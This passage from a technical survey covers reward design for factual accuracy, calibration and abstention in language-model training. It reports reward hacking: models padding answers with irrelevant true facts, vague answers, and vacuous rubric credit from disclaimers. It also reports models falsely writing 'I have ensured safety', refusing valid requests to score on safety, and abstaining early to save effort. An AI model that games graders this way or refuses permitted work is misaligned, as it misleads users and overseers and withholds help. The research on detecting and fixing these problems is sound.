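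| What the model writes | Claims | True claims (detail) | Precision | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 claims | 60 | 38 | 63% | 16 |
| The certain and the likely claims | 30 | 26 | 87% | 22 |
| Only the certain claims | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| One certain claim | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| The certain claims and 40 facts about the law | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The one-claim and ten-claim answers have the same precision. Detail works like accuracy grading because false claims lose no points, so the answer with 22 false claims scores highest among those about the lawyer. Subtracting false claims applies an error penalty of 1 to each false claim, and the 30-claim answer then scores highest among them. The padded answer scores at least as well as any other on all three measures, but it tells the reader no more about the lawyer than the ten-claim answer.

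### Training for true and relevant claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on rewards built from these measures. They counted claims with VeriScore, a procedure in which a language model splits an answer into claims and checks each one against Google search results. The original version took about two minutes per answer. The researchers brought this below five seconds, which made it fast enough to use during training. Their full reward is

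F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR,

where T is the number of claims and F the number that the search results support. R is 1 if a judge, the untrained Llama model, prefers the answer to one of its own, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

The researchers tested each version on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the untrained model's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

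| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

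Rewarding precision and detail together produced the highest precision but the lowest win rate. The model had raised its score by making true, general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

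The relevance term removed the incentive for such padding. In the biography example, adding the 40 general facts to the ten-claim answer raises the precision term by 0.07, but the model loses 0.1 if the judge then prefers the untrained model's answer. With a small weight on detail, padding gains 0.09 in total, which is still less than the loss. With λ = 0.1, it gains 0.22, which is more than the loss and fits the fall in the win rate to 45.7%.

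Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed here, though it often does. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. That step raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. The later training on precision may have avoided this loss partly because of the 1 in the denominator of the reward. The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that an answer with a single claim scores only 0.5 if the claim is true, while an answer with ten claims, all true, scores 0.91.

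Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training the model on pairs of answers of similar length but different precision. The resulting model's precision, 67.8%, was close to the best model's, and it averaged 25.7 supported claims, but it won only 37.8% of comparisons. The judge therefore valued much that precision and detail don't measure.

The judge's preference can't replace the fact-checking either. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had a precision of 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, a similar model that doesn't reason first. GPT-4o, the judge, still chose QwQ's answers 68% of the time. A reward based only on such a judge could train a model to invent detail.

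The 54.4% win rate is an average of results ranging from 65.2% on one set to 47.1% on a set of especially hard questions. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims still lacked support. No one checked the results by hand, because that would have cost about $4 per long answer.

### Vague answers

A model can also keep its precision high by making each claim less specific. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to a question about the benefits of exercise. One says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The other says that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. The second answer is vaguer but makes at least as many claims, and it would be very hard to show that any of them is false.

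The researchers tested whether reward models prefer such answers. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and developers use its scores to train other models. For 100 mostly scientific questions, the researchers wrote a vague and a specific version of the same answer and asked three people which was better. Four reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, so they matched people's choices no better than chance. Three commercial models used as judges also favoured vagueness more than people did.

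All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so their results are not independent evidence. The vague answers also covered more aspects of each topic, so the models may have been rewarding breadth. Further training on pairs in which the vague or otherwise flawed answer was marked as worse slightly reduced disagreement with people, from 39.4% to 32.5% across vagueness and four other flaws.

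### How judges mark words of uncertainty

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" leaves the claim unchanged, so a grader that checks only correctness should ignore it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested whether language models used as judges do so, in 2024 and with models that are now old. The researchers added words of doubt to answers that people had already marked as right or wrong, then gave each judge the question, the reference answer and the reworded answer. The table shows how often each judge accepted answers written by GPT-4.

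| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain, hedged | Wrong answers accepted: plain, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0%, 47.8% | 53.2%, 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8%, 91.8% | 32.1%, 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6%, 77.4% | 14.7%, 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5%, 88.5% | 8.3%, 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7%, 73.7% | 17.9%, 11.4% |

At these rates, a model with a 60% chance of being right would score an average of 0.63 points with GPT-4o as the judge if it answered plainly and 0.49 if it hedged. With GPT-4-turbo, it would score 0.55 for a plain answer and 0.58 for a hedged one. Whether hedging raised the average score therefore depended on the judge, even though the grading rule was the same. The wording hardly affected human judges, whose accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

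The effect could also reverse a ranking. When Llama 3 70B compared answers from two OpenAI models, it chose the stronger one's answers 58.6% of the time. Adding words of doubt to those answers lowered the figure to 22.8%.

Reward models had a similar bias, which could affect training directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same response. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the high score, even when people had rejected the response. The researchers also compared language models before and after training on human preferences, and found that the trained models' stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale.

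Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. One retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On grade-school maths, this reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary preference training and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The other remedy removed the stated confidence before scoring a response, then adjusted the score r̂ to

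r̂ + 2(r̂ − average)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and "average" is a running average of recent scores. Confidence then adds to the reward for better-than-average responses and subtracts from it for worse ones. But the adjustment changes in a straight line with s, so a model that fully exploited it would state only 0% or 100%. It has the same flaw as the absolute-difference score described earlier and is not a proper scoring rule. In practice it still improved calibration.

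Newer models show the same bias against doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard ranking. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank answers in this order: plain right, hedged right, hedged wrong, plain wrong. All five scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong answer. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

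Much of this bias came from a single direction in each model's internal activity, which separated hedged answers from plain ones. The researchers removed this direction before the model calculated a score, which let the model's own uncertainty influence the result. Afterwards, a reward model tended to score direct wording higher when it ranked the plain right answer above the plain wrong one, and hedged wording higher when it got that ranking wrong.

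### When hedging earns credit

A judge can also give credit to a response that hedges instead of answering. The best-documented cases come from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the weighted total is the reward.

In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only notes that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, yet the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit". A response that did ask for the location would earn the same credit on that criterion, so the criterion would not lead GRPO to favour the useful response.

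To measure how common this was, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete the content a criterion required, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general statements instead, the two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content therefore made some difference, but most of the credit didn't depend on it.

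The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with each of these judges. Its reward rose during training while its scores from three stronger judges fell. To fix this, they scored each response on whether it satisfied a criterion, contained the required content and supported it with evidence, then used the lowest of the three scores for that criterion. A general remark about regions would then fail on content, even if it scored well on satisfaction. They also rewrote loose criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". With these and other changes, accuracy on a set of biomedical research questions was 6 to 20 percentage points higher than after ordinary rubric training.

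A better judge doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on the response being correct or leaving something out. If a criterion only requires a response to mention a certain diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses that includes it would pass, whereas SimpleQA's graders give no point for a list that doesn't commit to one answer.

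Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, using a strong judge to supply the reward. When three leading models judged the responses using the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The responses became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that models can gain points by adding boilerplate disclaimers, but they did not measure how much of the gain came from them. They also caution that their analysis shows a correlation, and they trained only one model for each set-up.

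*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes related tactics, such as writing "I have ensured safety" without having done so, or refusing valid requests in order to score well on safety, even though this makes the answer less helpful.

These results are compatible with judges' bias against doubt. In the earlier tests, the hedge accompanied a definite answer that the judge could compare with a reference or another response. A rubric judge checks one criterion at a time, and a cautious general remark can seem to meet it. A model trained under both kinds of judge could learn to drop "probably" from its specific claims while adding noncommittal disclaimers.

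### Wording that matches the chance of being right

A useful hedge tells the reader how far to trust a particular claim. The ranking proposed by Fein and colleagues would encourage such hedges with suitable point values. Suppose a plain claim earns 1 point if right and loses 1 if wrong, while a hedged claim earns 0.8 if right and loses 0.4 if wrong. A model then scores best on average by leaving out claims with less than a 1/3 chance of being right, hedging those between 1/3 and 3/4, and stating the rest plainly. A reward model that scores plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones removes the reason to hedge.

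Models don't yet hedge this way by default. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models hedged rarely and inconsistently. In one of those studies, the confidence that models stated in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trained a model to write long answers that helped readers put accurate probabilities on related questions. It used simulated readers to make the training practical, but human readers' forecasts also became better calibrated. Accuracy was similar to or better than that of models trained for factuality alone. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and, in a simulated test, to biographies.

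More recently, in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence score to every sentence, separate from its wording. They compared each score with how consistently the model made the same claim across repeated samples. If a model states 90% confidence in a date but gives that date in only half of its samples, the score is too high. The model also had to predict how well its scores would match its consistency. When the prediction was accurate, training more strongly reinforced responses whose scores matched better than average.

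A second language model then revised the text to express the scores in suitable phrases. The researchers kept this step out of the training because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few stock expressions, and the usual measures don't penalise repetition. Across ten tasks, the method matched wording to the models' own confidence better than earlier methods, without reducing accuracy. Human evaluators preferred its wording to that of the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average.

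The rewriting step requires knowing how much confidence each phrase conveys. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) collected people's ratings of hedging expressions for this purpose. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead uses several language models to estimate a range of confidence for each phrase, then rewrites an answer with phrases that fit the target confidence.

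A model's wording can match its confidence even when its answer is wrong. For example, a model that gives the same wrong date in every sample would match its confidence by writing "certainly". Liu and colleagues therefore also rewarded correct answers and agreement between confidence and accuracy.

Calibrated wording also does not determine which claims belong in the answer. In the biography example, stating the 30 doubtful claims plainly loses an average of 6 points under an error penalty of 1. If the model gives an honest 40% confidence for each, the claims add an average of 4.8 points under the combined Brier score described earlier. The reader gets 12 more true claims, with a warning that most of the 30 are false. But the 40 general facts about the law would add 40 points under the same rule, so the grader would still have to check that each claim was relevant.

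## Reward designs meant to keep models working and committed

A model that abstains too often during training has few right answers to learn from. Researchers have tried to avoid this by making the model answer every question, crediting an abstention only when the model's other attempts fail, postponing the harsher reward until the model is more skilled, and treating "I don't know" as a request for another attempt.

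### Answering every question and reporting confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about a question, answer it, analyse how uncertain the answer was and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their reward is the combined score described earlier, a point for correctness minus the Brier loss. The model can't abstain during training. Whoever deploys the model later chooses a confidence threshold and withholds answers that fall below it. A model that states its confidence honestly gets a higher expected reward whenever its chance of being right improves, even if the answer is still too doubtful for some users.

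The researchers proved that this works with any proper scoring rule whose losses have a limit, given a large enough reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, has no such limit. If it replaced the Brier loss, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Its best answer would score higher than that only if it had more than about a 65% chance of being right.

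The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. For each question, they left in both, one or neither of the two paragraphs needed to answer it. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured within ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. The classifier is a second model trained to predict whether the accuracy-trained model's answers were right.

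| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right, six other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Accuracy reward and a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point. After training on maths, the combined reward gave 72.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the accuracy reward.

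The reward didn't make the model spend many more tokens working out its answers. Responses to HotpotQA questions averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after accuracy training, but most of the difference was the analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers told the model to skip that analysis, it used 113 tokens and got 61.7% right. Its calibration error rose only to 0.09, so the training improved calibration more than the extra reasoning did.

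Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a confidence threshold will separate correct answers from wrong ones. If a model is correct 62% of the time and states 62% confidence for every answer, its calibration error is zero, but any threshold keeps either all of its answers or none. On HotpotQA, the trained model gave a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

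### Why correctness needs extra weight

Che and colleagues also train a model to answer every question and report its confidence, as a way to prevent the collapse described earlier. Their composite reward gives correctness an adjustable weight α:

reward = α × correct + 1 − (q − correct)².

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a given confidence q, the expected reward changes with p, the chance of being right, at a rate of α − 1 + 2q. If the model reports its confidence honestly, q equals p and the rate is α − 1 + 2p. With the Brier score alone, α is 0 and the rate is 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. The table gives the expected reward for an honest model.

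| Chance of being right | Brier score alone (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

Rewarding a model with the Brier score alone would teach it to get worse at hard questions. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem would raise its reward from 0.79 to 0.91 if that chance fell to 10% and it reported the lower chance honestly.

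A weight of 1, which Damani and colleagues used, removes this incentive but creates a problem when a model states 0% confidence and happens to be right. The model gains a point for correctness and loses a point for its confidence, so it gets the same reward as if it had been wrong. GRPO then doesn't favor the right answer over a wrong one. With any weight above 1, the right answer gets a higher reward. The problem matters mainly for questions that the model almost never solves, and the small loss of accuracy on HotpotQA suggests that a weight of 1 is often enough.

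The composite reward avoids the collapse because every response contains a confidence report that training can correct. If a model is right 90% of the time (p) but states 1% confidence (q), the upward push on its confidence is 2(p − q), or 1.78. Under an error penalty, by contrast, the push towards answering almost disappears when the model rarely answers. Giving every report below the threshold the same score can bring the problem back. When Che and colleagues simulated this, the confidence settled at the threshold and the results were never better than with the full Brier score.

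In the simulation where a penalty of 4.5 had led the model to answer nothing, answering only when the reported confidence passed a threshold earned 97% of the best possible score. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with α = 2 on the mixture of questions that had made it stop answering. In three runs, coverage of the questions that the model got right more than 90% of the time rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. A perfect confidence signal would have let it answer nearly all of these questions. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier loss of 0.05.

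The experiment compared the composite reward with an error penalty, not with an accuracy reward. So it shows that a model can learn to answer better while learning to report confidence, but not that the model learns more than it would with an accuracy reward.

These runs also measured confidence by applying a simple classifier to the model's internal state, rather than using the model's words. Che and colleagues cite a finding by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) that the confidence models state tracks their commitment to an answer more than its correctness. Damani and colleagues saw a similar problem when they measured confidence by the probability of the answer's words. The probability was too high because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning. Their results show that training can bring stated confidence closer to correctness, although the error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions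 is still large.

### Confidence thresholds against trained penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on competition maths and reached the opposite conclusion to Che and colleagues. They trained one Qwen3.5-4B model to state its confidence, using a reward like Damani's. For each penalty, they withheld the model's answers when its stated confidence was below the correctness threshold, then compared the results with those of models they had trained separately with each penalty. The table gives right and wrong answers per 100 problems, and the last column gives the difference in points.

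| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold: right, wrong | Trained with the penalty: right, wrong | Lead of the penalty-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7, 11.3 | 88.5, 11.4 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3, 7.4 | 87.6, 6.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9, 5.8 | 85.8, 6.1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9, 5.8 | 81.8, 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7, 2.6 | 62.9, 2.8 | 18.6 |

The penalty-trained models did better whenever wrong answers lost points. Mohamadi and colleagues say this is because these models had an easier task. A penalty-trained model only has to learn whether to answer, while a confidence model has to learn an accurate probability for every answer, and an inaccurate probability near the threshold can change its decision. A perfectly calibrated model would make the same decisions with either method.

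Part of the gap arises because the confidence model's stated confidence is too low. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% withheld 38 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones, so about 92% of the answers in that range were right. Keeping them would have raised the model's score at a penalty of 10 from about 17 to 23 points, compared with 35 for the penalty-trained model. At a penalty of 2, using a 50% threshold instead of 67% would have cut the gap from 4.4 points to about 1. Correcting the stated confidence using questions with known answers, as Moon did with smaller models, might therefore close some of the gap. These estimates are optimistic because the threshold was chosen on the same problems used to measure the result.

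The two groups also tested very different situations.

| | Experiment favouring trained penalties | Experiment favouring confidence reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B |
| Questions | Competition maths | Short factual questions |
| Accuracy | 88% after accuracy training | At first 15–35% on most questions, at least 90% on the rest |
| Error penalties | 0 to 10 | 4.5 |
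| When the model could abstain | After reasoning | Before writing anything else |
| Source of the confidence | Stated by the model | Classifier reading its internal state |

In the maths experiment, answering every question lost points on average only when the penalty was 10. At the other penalties, the average score gave the model no reason to stop answering altogether. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, answering every question lost points from the start.

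The results are therefore compatible. Models seem to make better decisions when trained with a penalty if they can already solve most of their training questions, while compulsory answers are safer if they fail most of them. Mohamadi and colleagues' results on logic puzzles also support this, since their model stopped answering when they raised the penalty to 20. But the maths model trained with a penalty of 10 still answered two thirds of the problems, so starting below the threshold doesn't always make a model stop answering. Comparing both designs on hard reasoning problems, with a heavy penalty, would test this explanation more directly.

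### Crediting abstention only where attempts fail

Instead of removing "I don't know" from training, a designer can make its reward depend on how well the model does on the same question. *TIAR* starts from the ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1. GRPO already samples several responses to each question, and the share of right answers among those that attempt it gives an estimate of p. Abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p and gives up an expected gain of p, so the proposed value of an abstention is

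(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

The term 1 − 2p falls from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. Adding it directly to the reward would weaken the incentive for correct answers to hard questions. *TIAR* therefore calculates advantages from the ternary reward first, then adds the term to the advantage of each abstention.

Suppose one of eight responses is right, three are wrong and four are abstentions. The ternary reward gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.9 and each abstention about +0.4. Since only one of the four attempts is right (p = 25%), *TIAR* raises the advantage of each abstention to about +0.9 and leaves the right answer at +1.9. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining would instead lower the right answer's advantage to about +1.3.

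The adjustment strengthens whatever push the ternary reward already gives toward or away from abstaining. This should reduce needless abstention on easy questions. But when a group contains only errors and abstentions, the adjustment adds a full point to the advantage of abstaining, which could make a model abstain sooner on questions it might have learned to answer.

The measured gains were small. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 factual questions for 20 steps, then tested them on the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench. The main measure, abstention F1, combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. In the test of different adjustment strengths, the full adjustment beat the ternary reward on 17 of the 31 datasets, and average accuracy was 72.6% with the full adjustment and 72.7% with the ternary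 reward. At 30% of full strength, both F1 and accuracy collapsed, which is hard to explain because no adjustment and the full adjustment both worked. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may account for much of the difference.

Gao and colleagues use a sharper rule in KARL. If at least one sampled response to a question is right, right answers earn +1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. "I don't know" therefore earns the same as a wrong guess when the model sometimes solves the question.

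This rule encourages the model to attempt questions as long as it already attempts enough of them. If seven other responses all attempt the question, abstaining earns +1 only when all seven fail, so answering has the higher expected reward when its chance of being right is above about 20%. If only one other response attempts it, the threshold is 50%. If no other response does, abstaining is certain to earn +1, so the rule doesn't encourage a model that has almost stopped answering to answer more.

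To avoid that state, Gao and colleagues train in two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use an accuracy reward and the rest use the new rule. When a group on the accuracy half contains only errors and abstentions, every response earns 0, so the group does not push the model towards abstaining. In the second stage, every question uses the new rule. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with scores in points per 100 questions.

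| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error loses 1 | Score if an error loses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 13 | −75 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23 | 0 |
| New rule throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 22 | −6 |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% | 19 | −44 |
| Both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26 | −7 |

When the new rule was used throughout training, it did about as well as the ternary reward, so most of the improvement came from the first stage. Per 100 questions, the ternary reward gave 21 fewer right answers than accuracy training, and the full method recovered about 8 of them. It also made about 5 more errors than the ternary reward, so it is better only if an error loses less than about 1.5 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, the full method gave 14 more right answers and 19 more wrong ones than the ternary reward,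 so it is better only if an error loses less than about 0.75 points.

The full method also lowered accuracy less than the ternary reward did on reasoning tasks, although the training questions were factual. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult problems, Llama's accuracy was 64.3% before training, 53.4% after training with the ternary reward, and 62.5% after training with KARL. KARL still reduced errors from 33.6% to 26.2%.

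The model must still abstain sometimes at the end of the first stage. When the researchers used only the accuracy reward in that stage, the model stopped abstaining entirely. It never started again in the second stage, because there were no abstentions to reward.

### Paying generously first, then cutting the reward

Bottman and Oblomkov also raise the model's skill before making the reward harsher, and they give a rule for when to change it. They tested the schedule on the logic task described earlier, where the ratio pr/b compares the expected reward for an answer that needs a valid demonstration with the certain reward for the other answer. The schedule starts with a ratio above 1. Once training has raised p, it lowers r to a level that would have put the ratio below 1 for the original model but does not for the improved one.

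On the harder version of the task, 66% of the original model's demonstrations were valid. The researchers then trained the model for 200 steps, rewarding only answers with a valid proof or demonstration, which raised that rate to 77%. Next, they introduced the guaranteed reward and set r to 1.39 times b. This gave the improved model a ratio of 1.07, compared with the 0.92 the original model would have had.

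In three runs, the improved model always correctly answered "does not follow" for at least 67% of the statements that didn't follow, and it finished between 78% and 82%. When the original model trained with the same rewards from the start, its rate fell to between 4% and 15%, then rose to between 20% and 47% by the end. The improved model had more training in total, but the original model was still far from a full recovery after 160 steps.

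On the easier version, the researchers trained a model for 100 steps with a ratio of 3, then cut it to 0.95. By then the model's success rate had risen from 77% to 87%, so the ratio for the improved model was 1.06, and it kept giving at least 89% of the correct "does not follow" answers. When they replaced the checker with random rewards during the first 100 steps, the success rate didn't rise, and after the same cut the model fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. Rewarding checked work therefore prevented the fall.

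For error penalties, the same approach would start with a small penalty and raise it once the model's accuracy exceeds the threshold for the larger one. In the experiment on grade-school maths, accuracy under the lowest penalty rose above the threshold for a penalty of 3, but the experiment didn't test a change of penalty. The first stage of KARL suggests that a model might stop saying "I don't know" before the larger penalty is introduced. This was less of a risk on the logic task, because the answer with the certain payment was correct for the other statements and the model kept using it.

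Too large a reward for the harder answer also does harm. In the programming task described earlier, two models trained with a ratio of 2 still recognised 79% and 78% of the correct programs after 100 steps, about the same as before training or slightly better. With a ratio of 3, these figures fell to 13% and 30% within 40 steps and had recovered only to 45% and 52% by step 100. By then the models found 93% and 87% of bugs, but they also reported bugs in about half of the working programs. Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted a ceiling of about 2.2 from measurements taken before training. They recommend a ratio above 1 by some margin but below such a ceiling.

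When a program can check a demonstration of either possible answer, a designer can avoid the problem by rewarding only valid demonstrations. A program can't check "I don't know" this way, because a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model couldn't have found the answer.

### Using an abstention to ask again

Mohamadi and colleagues found signs that their penalty-trained models often abstained before they had done all they could. On one logic puzzle, the accuracy-trained model was right on every attempt, but the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained 72% of the time. Sometimes it followed the same reasoning as the accuracy-trained model but stopped one step before the solution. Of 44 abstentions that the researchers read, 59% mentioned time or effort, such as "This is taking too long". Only 14% described reasoning that had become stuck.

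Their remedy is to ask again when a model abstains. Besides giving the same model more attempts, they pass the question through a cascade of models trained with progressively smaller penalties. The model trained with a penalty of 10 goes first. If it abstains, the question passes to the model trained with a penalty of 5, and so on down to the accuracy-trained model. The cascade returns the first answer it gets. On the logic puzzles, it answered 88.1% correctly with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle, compared with 84% for the accuracy-trained model alone.

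The next table shows what each additional model contributed on competition maths. The last column, calculated from the results, gives the error penalty below which adding that model improves the score.

| Penalties of the models used | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average queries | Worth adding if an error loses less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.00 | |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 | 7.5 |
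| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 1.46 | 4.7 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 | 2.9 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 | 0.5 |

A user can therefore choose where to stop based on how harmful an error would be. The last model, which was trained for accuracy, was right on only about a third of the problems it received, so including it makes sense only when errors matter little.

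The cascade's advantage over a single model is modest in the middle of this range. The model trained with a penalty of 1 got 87.6% of problems right and 6.3% wrong on its own. The first four models together got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, but this required training four models and making about 50% more queries. The advantage is clearer at high penalties, where adding the second model to the most cautious one produced 20 more right answers per 100 problems and fewer than 3 extra errors.

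Another option is to use the extra computation to generate more answers from the accuracy-trained model. Its most common answer across 16 attempts was right on 91.1% of the maths problems, compared with 90.0% for the full cascade, but this took about ten times as many queries. With four attempts it was right on 90.2%, still slightly more than the cascade.

On the logic puzzles, voting raised the accuracy-trained model only from 85% to 88%, while the model trained with a penalty of 1 reached 92.5% through the repeated attempts described earlier. The latter's wrong or unreadable answers rose from about 3% to 7%, since each new attempt could also end in a mistake. But it gained almost four right answers for each additional failure, so trying again was worthwhile unless the penalty for an error was more than about 4 points.
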